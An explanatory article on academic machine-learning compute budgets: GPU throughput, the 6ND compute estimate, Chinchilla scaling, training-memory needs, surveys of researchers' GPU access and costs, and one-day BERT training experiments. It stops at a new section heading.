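# Compute budgets in academic machine-learning research and the experiments they allow

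## What is a compute budget, and what does one GPU provide?

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a computer runs data through it, measures the error in the output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many thousands of times. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so researchers describe the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. They measure compute in FLOP (one FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). Most researchers train on GPUs, which are processors originally designed for computer graphics that can perform many operations at once. A compute budget is the total compute that a person or group can use for a project. People state it in FLOP, in GPU-hours (one GPU used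 for one hour) or in money.

Leading companies train models on many thousands of GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that they commonly had one to eight GPUs, for days or at best weeks. At that scale, a single GPU is the natural unit for measuring a compute budget.

### Speed, memory and time

A GPU has a speed, which manufacturers give in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and a memory, which they give in gigabytes. A researcher has the GPU for a limited time, and speed multiplied by time gives the total compute. A small total still allows pretraining, which means training a model from random parameters on a large general dataset, but only for small models. If a model and the data structures needed to train it do not fit in the GPU's memory, even a ten-minute run is impossible without special measures. The time limit also matters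 separately from the total compute. On a shared cluster that reclaims its GPUs after two days, a researcher doing a three-week run has to keep saving the run, rejoining the queue and resuming.

A GPU's advertised speed is a peak, and real runs fall short of it because the processor spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other GPUs. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes training software for consumer cards and reports utilisation of 59 to 81 per cent on a single RTX 4090 gaming card in 16-bit arithmetic, but only 37 to 44 per cent on a machine with four professional L40S cards. Utilisation is much lower in less careful setups: Khandelwal and colleagues found that estimates based on peak speed were about six times too optimistic for language models trained with default software settings, which implies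 a utilisation of about 17 per cent. For planning, 40 per cent is a fair assumption.

### Counting the operations in a run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. For such models a researcher can estimate the compute before starting. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximation that the field still uses:

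C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting the operations per parameter for each token, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generation model, explains. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass adds four more because it calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on each layer's inputs, and each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

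The formula omits some work, chiefly the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. (Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the standard design for language models, relates each token to the earlier ones.) The omission usually makes little difference. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that a fuller count was 1.10 times 6ND for a model of 305 million parameters and 0.99 times 6ND for one of 6.8 billion. But the omission matters for long texts. *CWM* counts attention as adding, for each token, six times the product of text length, model width and number of layers. For a model shaped like the 305-million one (20 layers, width 1,024), that adds about 14 per cent to the formula's total at 2,048 tokens of text, and more than 200 per cent at 32,768.

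### Dividing compute between model size and data

The same C can pay for a large model that sees little text or a small one that sees a great deal. To find the better split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

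The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of data. The remaining letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs, though they still disagree about the best method. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and refitted the formula to 240 of the runs, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

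Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Their work is the source of the rule of thumb that a compute-optimal model (the one with the lowest loss for its compute) is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. One of the paper's three methods, a fitted formula, originally implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the other two. The corrected fit gives about 20.

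Later work has qualified the tokens-per-parameter ratio. Tokens vary in how much text they hold, and *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the stable ratio is bytes of text per parameter, so the right number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. Studies also disagree about whether the ratio stays constant as budgets grow. *Skaling* (2026) finds that it falls with compute, which would mean that small budgets call for more tokens per parameter than large ones. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) analyses the same set of runs, known as Farseer, and finds that the optimal model size grows as the square root of compute, which keeps the ratio constant.

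*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model have good reason to make it small and train it far longer, because a small model takes less compute to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives training ratios for 257 published base models. Below 1 billion parameters, the median dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) was trained on about 6,800 tokens per parameter, which is 340 times the rule of thumb. The median was about 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion parameters, and about 210 between 10 and 100 billion. A small model that takes one day to train at 20 tokens per parameter would take most of a year at 6,800. The rule is still useful for estimating the compute an experiment needs, but it badly underestimates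 the compute needed to match a model that anyone can download.

### One GPU for one day

The A100 is a data-centre GPU common in universities. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 TFLOP/s, or 3.12 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.

With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, and the compute formula becomes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Dividing the day's compute by 120 and taking the square root gives N ≈ 300 million parameters and D ≈ 6 billion tokens.

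The refitted scaling law predicts a loss of about 2.91 for this model, including 0.54 from its limited size and 0.55 from its limited data. With the same day of compute, a 1-billion-parameter model could train on only 1.8 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 3.03. A 100-million-parameter model could train on 18 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.98. A threefold error in model size, in either direction, therefore raises the predicted loss by around 0.1, so the exact ratio of tokens to parameters matters little.

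The same arithmetic works for other cards. Khandelwal and colleagues give about 70 TFLOP/s for the RTX 3090, an older gaming card that many academic groups own. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* listed the newer RTX 5090 at $1,999 for its launch in January 2025. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second), but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip many zeros. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs* gives 209.5 TFLOP/s for ordinary 16-bit training, one sixteenth of the advertised figure. Schultheis and Alistarh give 989 TFLOP/s for the H100, the data-centre successor to the A100.

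| GPU | Memory | Peak 16-bit speed | FLOP in a day at 40% | Compute-optimal model from one day | Days for 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 70 TFLOP/s | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 140 million parameters, 2.8 billion tokens | 50 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 209.5 TFLOP/s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 250 million parameters, 4.9 billion tokens | 17 |
| A100 | 80 GB | 312 TFLOP/s | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 300 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 11 |
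| H100 | 80 GB | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 530 million parameters, 10.7 billion tokens | 3.5 |

These are estimates, and measured training times can differ from them a good deal. The H100 is 14 times as fast as the RTX 3090, but the model it can train in a day is less than four times as large, because compute grows with the square of the parameter count (120N²). A model ten times larger also needs ten times the data, so it takes a hundred times the compute. The projections of Hoffmann and colleagues show about the same growth, from 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP for 1 billion parameters to 1.23 × 10²² for 10 billion. On the A100, going from 300 million parameters to 3 billion raises the training time from one day to a hundred. The refitted law predicts that the loss would fall from 2.91 to 2.30, against a floor of 1.82.

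Because training compute grows with the square of model size, an error in estimated utilisation has a proportionally smaller effect on the size of model a GPU can train. At 17 per cent utilisation instead of 40, the A100 can still train a model of about 190 million parameters in a day. The same relationship means that small models need far less compute than large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million, or 65,536 at 4 million.

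### What fits in memory

A model in use needs two bytes per parameter if its weights are 16-bit numbers. Training needs several times more. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out the total for the usual arrangement, mixed-precision training with Adam. Mixed precision means doing most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers while keeping a more exact 32-bit copy of the weights. Adam is a popular optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates, and it keeps two running averages for every parameter. For each parameter the card therefore has to hold:

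- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction in which to change it
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still follows the convention of counting 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Dividing a card's memory by 16 bytes gives a ceiling of 1.5 billion parameters for 24 GB, 2 billion for 32 GB and 5 billion for 80 GB.

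The practical limit is lower, because the card must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. Their size depends on how much text the card processes at once. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at about 60 GB with a batch of 32 texts of roughly a thousand tokens each. Discarding most activations and recomputing them later cuts this to about 8 GB but requires 33 per cent more computation. Researchers can also process a large batch in small pieces and add up the gradients before each update. But even without activations, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model fills a 24 GB card. On a 16 GB card, Schultheis and Alistarh could train a 0.5-billion-parameter model without memory-saving methods but ran out of memory at 1.5 billion.

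Whether memory or time is the main limit depends on the experiment. An 80 GB A100 can hold the training state of a 5-billion-parameter model, but training that model compute-optimally would take about nine months, so time is the main limit in pretraining. In fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, the main limit is memory. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens requires 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would take the A100 less than an hour, but at 16 bytes per parameter it also requires 112 GB of memory, more than the A100 has.

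Some implementations save GPU memory by dropping the 32-bit copy of the weights, which leaves the 12 bytes per parameter that *MegaTrain* (2026) counts as the minimum. Others offload part of the training state to the computer's main memory and fetch it as needed. Using offloading and other memory savings, Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB gaming card, and *MegaTrain* describes a method for training models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. These methods don't make the GPU's arithmetic faster. The 16 GB card processed 1,400 tokens per second, and at that rate the 140 billion tokens of a compute-optimal run would take over three years. Offloading therefore helps mostly with fine-tuning and other short runs.

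A group with several GPUs can instead divide the training state among them. By the same count, eight A100s can hold up to about 40 billion parameters. The cards then have to exchange data constantly, and part of a data-centre GPU's price pays for the connection between them. In the comparison by Schultheis and Alistarh, an H100 costs 15 times as much as an RTX 4090 and has 6 times the speed, 3.3 times the memory and 14 times the bandwidth between cards.

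### The cost of a run and the cost of a project

The estimates so far cover one run that works the first time, but a research project contains many runs. To show that a new method is better than an existing one, a researcher has to train both and try several values of each method's hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update). Results also vary with the random starting parameters and the order of the data, so the researcher repeats runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix this randomness. Some runs crash, and others turn out to contain a bug.

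A small hypothetical project might compare two methods on three datasets. On each dataset, trying ten settings per method takes 20 runs, and repeating the best setting of each method with four more seeds brings the total to 28. Three datasets therefore need 84 runs, or 105 with an extra quarter allowed for failures. If each run trains a 300-million-parameter model in one A100-day, the project needs four GPUs for nearly four weeks. A researcher with a single A100 for 30 days could use that time to train one model of about 1.6 billion parameters, or to run the whole comparison with models of about 160 million.

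Real projects look similar. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the search for good hyperparameters took about as much compute as the runs used to fit the scaling law. Khandelwal and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours, or 83 GPU-days, just to time nearly 3,000 training configurations for a few steps each, without training any model to the end. Lourie and colleagues note that experiments, not the final training run, now account for most of the expense of developing a model. As a test case, they studied where in a transformer to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in a stable range. This took 1,535 runs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, which by their conversion rates used less compute in total than five runs at 1 billion.

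## How much compute do academic researchers have?

Evidence about academic compute comes from surveys of researchers and from the hardware that authors mention in their papers. The survey by Khandelwal and colleagues is the most direct, because they asked what one person could use for one project. A departmental total would not show how many people share the machines. They ran the survey for three weeks in April 2024, sharing it by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, and about 60 per cent of them were PhD students.

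The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most popular cards were the RTX 3090, the A6000 (a workstation card with 48 GB of memory) and the A100, and 10 per cent of respondents had access to H100s. The type of GPU matters as much as the number, since an RTX 3090 is less than a quarter as fast as an A100.

For 41 per cent of respondents, the institution's cluster had no multi-node support, so a single job could use only the GPUs in one machine, which rarely has more than eight. Most respondents (70 to 80 per cent) used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones. Only 17 per cent reported pretraining, and their models had under 1 billion parameters.

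Sixty-six per cent of survey respondents rated their access to GPUs at 3 out of 5 or lower, where a 3 meant being able to run "many but not all" of the experiments they wanted. The figure therefore includes both people who can hardly work and people who have to give up an occasional large run.

The 50 respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, and the bias could run either way. Researchers unhappy with their cluster may have been more likely to answer, while Twitter and Slack probably reach well-connected departments more easily than isolated ones. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points for most of these figures. Students may also not know about money that their supervisors could spend. The range of one to eight GPUs is more reliable than any single percentage, because a count based on published papers gives nearly the same result.

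### GPU counts in published papers

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with the 34,828 papers that eight leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and selected the 5,889 about foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data for others to adapt. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to search each paper for the number and type of GPUs.

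The median accepted paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46.42, more than eleven times as high, and the standard deviation was 932.74. A gap this large arises when most projects are small and a few are very large. These figures imply that at least one paper had a recorded count of about 18,800 GPUs or more. In any set of positive numbers, the largest is at least the mean of the squares divided by the mean, which here is (932.74² + 46.42²) / 46.42.

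The count of 18,800 GPUs may be real, or GPT-4o mini may have misread another figure, such as a number of GPU-hours. Only about one paper in six gave a GPU count, so the statistics rest on roughly a thousand papers, and this one entry would account for around 40 per cent of the mean. The mean therefore does not describe a typical project. The median would hardly change if the entry were wrong.

The median is based on published GPU counts, which often understate what projects use. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors in late 2024, and for 140 papers they could compare the author's answer with the published number. In 46 per cent of these cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15 per cent the author had used fewer. Respondents explained that some experiments never reached the final paper, and that they often worked on several clusters but reported only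 the one that ran most of the experiments.

About a fifth of the papers had a senior author in a company, yet GPU counts did not differ much between academia and industry. This is probably because many company researchers publish modest projects at these conferences, while their employers' largest training runs mostly do not appear there. Industry did dominate the top of the range in total computing speed. Among the categories the study compared, only pretraining papers stood out, with significantly more GPUs than papers about post-training or about using finished models.

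### Unequal access before the chatbot boom

An older survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023), found the same lopsided distribution. It covered 312 members of the language-processing community, reached in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, through Twitter and the mailing list of the field's main association. About a quarter of them worked in industry, and nobody replied from Africa.

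Of the 229 respondents who gave a number of GPUs, 62 per cent had fewer than eight. Together they reported about 11,200 GPUs, and 15 people accounted for 85.6 per cent of them. Another 87.8 per cent of respondents had only 9.7 per cent of the GPUs, an average of about five each. In the previous year, a lack of compute had prevented 57.4 per cent of participants from running an experiment that mattered to one of their projects.

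Researchers at large companies reported the most GPUs and students the fewest, but no difference between any two job groups was statistically significant. A few people in every group had far more GPUs than the rest. Researchers at small companies had few GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, presumably because they had chosen experiments that their GPUs could handle.

The concentration at the top may be somewhat exaggerated. The question was about the average number of GPUs "available to you", so a person with an account on a shared 3,000-GPU cluster could answer 3,000 even if they could only ever use a fraction of it. The figure of about five GPUs each for the large majority is less prone to that error and is close to the 2024 survey results.

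### Owning and renting

In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, which would have let them rent extra GPUs by the hour. They relied on machines that their institutions had bought.

Price is a large part of the reason. The same paper puts the price of an eight-GPU A100 machine at under $200,000, and the price of reserving one from Amazon for five years at about $650,000. Eight GPUs provide about 350,000 GPU-hours over five years, so reserving costs $1.86 per GPU-hour and buying costs 57 cents or less. The purchase price excludes electricity, cooling and maintenance staff, but those would have to cost $90,000 a year to make buying as expensive as reserving.

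The table shows what the hardware cost in September 2024. The third column includes about $10,500 for a server that can hold eight cards, and the last column is that total divided by the machine's peak 16-bit speed.

| GPU | Price of one card | Machine with eight | Cost per TFLOP/s of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (second-hand) | $1,300 | $21,000 | $37 |
| A6000 | $4,800 | $49,000 | $41 |
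| A100 | $19,000 | $163,000 | $65 |
| H100 | $30,000 | $251,000 | $32 |

Old gaming cards gave almost as much speed for the money as an H100, which helps explain why so many groups still had them. However, they had less memory and slower connections between cards.

The case for owning has probably weakened since. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual deals with specialist GPU-rental firms put the H100 at $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. An H100 does about three times the work of an A100 in an hour. Matching four A100s running all year would therefore take about 11,000 H100-hours, or $30,000 at the lower price. A machine with four A100s cost $85,000 in 2024, or $17,000 a year over five years, before electricity and staff. Renting is still more expensive than owning,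 but the gap is much smaller than it was with Amazon's five-year reservation.

Renting compute for a single project is quite inexpensive. The hypothetical comparison of two methods in the previous section, with its 105 runs of one A100-day each, would take about 800 H100-hours and cost around $2,200 to rent. A student with no cloud budget cannot pay even that, but time on the university's cluster is usually free for students.

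Rental prices are rising faster for newer chips than for older ones. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief from December 2026, cites figures from the market-data firm Silicon Data showing that the price for immediate rental of the B200, a successor to the H100, rose by 28 per cent between May and November. This was a larger rise than for the H100 or A100. The price of two-year B200 contracts rose by only 14 per cent, which favours customers who can commit money far ahead. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 per GPU-hour, but this is an "implied" price and may not match what a customer would pay.

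### Queues and caps

A university gets the most from its machines by keeping them busy, but this makes users wait. One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues reported waits of "up to 2 to 3 days", and another said waits grew much longer around deadlines. Researchers in the same field submit to the same few conferences, so they all want the GPUs in the same weeks. These individual remarks don't show how long the average wait is.

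A queue delays a project more when the researcher has to join it many times. Suppose a project needs ten one-day runs, and the researcher needs the result of each to choose the next. If GPUs are always available, the work takes ten days. If there is a wait of two and a half days before every run, it takes 35 days for the same compute. The median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days, so the extra 25 days would be about a fifth of its length.

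If the ten runs don't depend on one another, the researcher can submit them together and may have to wait only once. A queue therefore adds little delay to a planned search over learning rates but a lot to debugging, where a run may crash after ten minutes and the corrected version has to wait again. This makes a research group's own small GPUs valuable even when the university has a much faster cluster. A student can find the bugs on a desktop RTX 3090 and use the cluster for runs that are likely to work.

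Many clusters also limit how many GPUs one person can use at once, so the size of a university's cluster is a poor guide to what its students can use. Harvard's Kempner Institute has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States, with 1,144 GPUs. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), the institute's standard policy limits each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people may share, to 96. A researcher there can have four times as many GPUs as the typical respondent to the 2024 survey, but only 1.4 per cent of the cluster.

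### Differences between institutions and countries

The Kempner cluster is large because Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave the institute $500 million, to be spread over 15 years. A Yale task force reported that $150 million of it was for computing, including engineers' salaries. An expansion announced in March 2026 more than doubled the cluster, which now includes 384 H100s and 424 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The institute's own affiliates get priority.

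Harvard is considering a second cluster of about the same size, open to the whole university, for roughly $25 million, though the sum was not final in October. The institute's co-director, Bernardo Sabatini, told The Harvard Crimson that this could double the university's AI computing capacity and would let researchers use a significant number of GPUs for months. He called demand on campus "essentially infinite", so doubling capacity may increase the size of the largest projects more than it shortens the queue.

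Few institutions have donors on that scale. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. A respondent in Oman said GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East, while one in Switzerland was looking forward to a national system with 10,000 H100s for all Swiss universities. These anecdotes show that access to compute varies widely, but they can't be used to rank countries.

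National systems can make up for a poor local supply, but they cover only part of the need. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Technopolis, which found that almost half of British users got their compute from local or private clusters. National facilities supplied just under a third of academic use. The survey probably reached too many users of the national machines, so the true share of local clusters may be higher. A separate evaluation found that Britain's two new AI supercomputers had met demand in their first phase, but that capacity was already starting to constrain use as the government also offered time to start-ups.

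Australia's two national supercomputing centres, NCI and Pawsey, told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that demand for research compute was about three times capacity, according to Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (2026). NCI's director said the centre had 120 next-generation GPUs, while South Korea had just bought 8,500 for research and Singapore had opened a centre with 1,500. NCI serves researchers across the country, but its 120 next-generation GPUs are only about a tenth of the number of GPUs at the Kempner Institute.

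"Three times" is best read as a rough figure, because the centres were asking for money and people tend to request more free computer time than they would use if they had to pay. Pawsey's chief executive expects a replacement for its main machine, which cost A$48 million, to cost four to five times as much, largely because the AI boom has driven up the price of components. The centres say that, on current funding, NCI's next machine will be smaller than its present one and Pawsey's will not be replaced. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reports that Australian academics are already turning to private facilities, which may not suit their work.

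### Paying for models and agents

GPU counts leave out the fast-growing cost of using models that run on somebody else's hardware. A researcher who sends questions to a closed model through its API (the interface that lets a program call the model) needs no GPU, but pays for every input and output token. Such work is common. Almost half of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues classified were mainly about running trained models, and OpenAI's closed GPT models were among the most used, behind Meta's downloadable Llama models.

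Agents increase the cost further. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. This can take thousands of times as many tokens as answering a single question. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That is slightly more than the cost of renting the GPUs for the entire 105-run project. At that rate, 83 working days of use would cost about $200,000, the price of an eight-GPU A100 machine.

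OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, so the figure is a better measure of how much its researchers use them than of what that use costs the company. A university has to pay as a customer, and the money buys nothing it can reuse, whereas a GPU bought for one project is still available for the next. A group can avoid the charges by running an open-weight model on its own hardware, but then the agent and the experiments have to share the same four GPUs.

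Universities' spending on API access is much harder to establish than which GPUs they have. Hao and colleagues asked their 229 respondents about API costs but reported no figures in the paper. At Harvard, the $25 million for GPUs would come out of a $50 million research fund. The university's announcement lists "leading AI models", servers and cloud computing among the things the fund will support. According to The Harvard Crimson, the university has not said publicly how it will divide the money.

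## What can be trained from scratch on one GPU or a few?

A group with four GPUs can pretrain a language model of about a billion parameters in a few weeks, but only if the run fits in the GPUs' memory and uses them efficiently. Researchers use standard techniques to meet these conditions. Some save memory but slow training, while others speed up training but reduce precision or flexibility.

### Making a run fit

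Gradient accumulation lets a GPU with little memory train with a large batch. Each weight update in the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, used 1,024 texts of about 2,000 tokens each. No single card can hold the activations for that many texts. If a card can hold 16, the software runs the forward and backward passes on 16 texts, adds the gradients to a running total, and does this 64 times before it updates the weights. Apart from rounding, the update is the same as with one large batch, and so is the amount of arithmetic. Very small pieces slow training, because a GPU needs many parallel operations to run at full speed.

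Activation checkpointing, the usual way to discard activations and recompute them later, stores them only at selected layers. During the backward pass, it recomputes the rest from the nearest stored ones. Recomputing everything amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the 6ND formula's six operations per parameter per token to eight, a third more computation.

Sharding divides the training state among several cards, whereas in ordinary multi-GPU training every card holds a full copy. A 1-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of training state, 12 GB of which is the optimiser's (Adam's two averages and the 32-bit copy of the weights). On four cards, dividing only the optimiser's part reduces each card's share from 16 GB to 7 GB. Dividing the gradients as well brings it to 5.5 GB, and dividing the weights too brings it to 4 GB. This last step slows training the most, because each card must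 fetch a layer's missing weights from the others whenever it needs them.

Offloading to main memory also works with a single GPU, but the slow connection between them makes it a last resort for models that would not fit otherwise.

A compiler can save time by merging kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. With default software, each step of a layer has its own kernel, which reads its input from the card's memory and writes its result back. Merging several steps into one kernel avoids much of this reading and writing. For attention, programmers have written a still faster kernel by hand, called FlashAttention. But such kernels exist only for established designs, so a researcher who invents a new kind of attention may have to write a kernel for it before it can compete with the old kind on speed.

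Low-precision numbers take up less memory and a GPU multiplies them faster, but small weight updates can be lost to rounding. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe this happening while fine-tuning a Tamil language model. Their software kept the weights only in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, and had no 32-bit copy. Any update smaller than about 0.2 per cent of a weight rounds to nothing in bfloat16. The learning rate was low, and only about 1 per cent of the parameters changed.

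### How long a run takes

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the combined effect of these techniques by timing nine language and vision models with published training settings on one, two, four and eight GPUs of four types. They kept fast kernels, compilation and a quicker mode for 32-bit arithmetic on wherever the software supported them, since these have no drawback for the user. They then tested the combinations of checkpointing, sharding and offloading, 12 on one GPU and 22 on several. They left out anything that might change the trained model, such as a different optimiser or 8-bit arithmetic.

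Training the Pythia models was on average 4.3 times as fast with the best settings as with the defaults. On several GPUs, all 20 combinations of Pythia model and GPU type worked with the best settings, while 9 of them did not work with the defaults.

On several GPUs, the memory-saving methods often made training faster because the freed memory allowed larger batches, and in some cases they cut the time by 71 per cent. On a single GPU, they always slowed the Pythia models down. The median combination of methods was 1.7 times slower than using none, so choosing one at random is a bad idea. Testing all the combinations takes about two hours, which is little compared with a training run of several weeks.

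The table gives the best times for the Pythia models, in days. Each model trains on about 300 billion tokens.

| Model | One RTX 3090 | Four RTX 3090s | One A100 | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 41 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia-410M | 151 | 35 | 50 | 12 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 370 | 77 | 72 | 18 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,515 | 485 | 342 | 71 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | does not fit | 1,769 | does not fit | 170 | 32 |

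The paper's main example is Pythia-1B, which takes 18 days on four A100s (41 with default settings) or 72 days on one. These times look too short. With N = 10⁹ and D = 3 × 10¹¹, the formula C = 6ND gives 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. An A100 running at peak speed performs 1.94 × 10²¹ FLOP in 72 days, so the implied utilisation is 93 per cent, or about 98 per cent with the paper's own, slightly higher operation count. Even the specialised software of Schultheis and Alistarh reached at most 81 per cent. Some of the RTX 3090 results are impossible by this arithmetic. The paper reports that eight of these cards can train Pythia-1B in 30 days, but they would have to run at over 120 per cent of their peak speed to do so.

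Khandelwal and colleagues extrapolated each training time from three forward and backward passes and three updates on random data, so any error in those few seconds of measurement carries over to the estimate for the whole run. At 60 per cent utilisation, which is still good, Pythia-1B would take 111 days on one A100 and 28 days on four. The paper's conclusion still holds, since some of the academics it surveyed could use four GPUs for weeks, but the times in the table are best treated as best cases when planning a run.

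Pythia-6.9B does not fit on any single card in the benchmark, even with offloading. Its training state is about 110 GB, and the test machines had 64 GB of main memory for each GPU. The limit is probably those machines rather than offloading itself, since Schultheis and Alistarh trained a model of similar size on a 16 GB card.

### A language model in one day

The benchmark measured how long fixed recipes took, whereas two earlier experiments fixed the time and changed the recipe to try to match BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in missing words in a text, and researchers then fine-tune it for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Google trained it for four days on 16 TPUs, its own AI processors.

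In *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget* (2021), Izsak, Berchansky and Levy limited training to 24 hours on one server with eight 12 GB graphics cards, and put the cost at $50 to $100 per run. They cut the texts to 128 tokens and trained the larger of the two BERT designs, since a large model learns more from each text. Their model scored 81.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 81.5 for Google's smaller BERT. Training the smaller BERT with Google's code would have taken almost six days on the same server.

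The learning-rate schedule was an important part of the recipe. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero during a run, and the model improves a good deal as the rate nears zero. A schedule written for a run of several days does not reach that phase in 24 hours. Izsak and colleagues got their best results when the rate reached zero exactly as the time ran out. With the same settings and no further tuning, a model trained on French text scored 78.5 per cent on a standard test, against 79.1 for an established French model.

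The 24 hours do not include the search for these settings, which covered 108 combinations. After three hours, the team stopped runs that were failing, and after twelve, it stopped the worse half of the rest. Even with these early stops, the search could have taken up to 81 days of server time, which would cost $4,000 to $8,000 at the paper's prices.

Geiping and Goldstein (2022), in *Cramming*, reduced the hardware to a single card. Their rules were strict:

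- The model is a transformer of any size that learns from scratch by filling in missing words.
- No existing pretrained model may play any part, not even in choosing the data.
- Training lasts 24 hours on one GPU. Downloading and preparing the text does not count towards the limit.
- The test is GLUE, with brief fine-tuning and the same settings for every task.

Their main GPU was the RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018. At peak speed it performs about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a day, less than a hundredth of what Google's processors could have performed during BERT's original training.

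| Model | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| BERT design without pretraining | 45.5 |
| BERT's original recipe, one day on an RTX 2080 Ti | 52.0 |
| Recipe of Izsak and colleagues, one day on an RTX 2080 Ti | 69.7 |
| Cramming recipe, one day on an RTX 2080 Ti | 78.3 |
| Fully trained BERT | 80.9 |

Pretraining raises BERT's score by 35.4 points, and a model pretrained for one day on a single gaming card gained 32.8. Much of the remaining gap comes from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, on which the one-day model scored 47.2 and BERT 56.5. The recipe of Izsak and colleagues did worse in this setting because its large model was poorly suited to one small card.

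### Why new architectures barely helped

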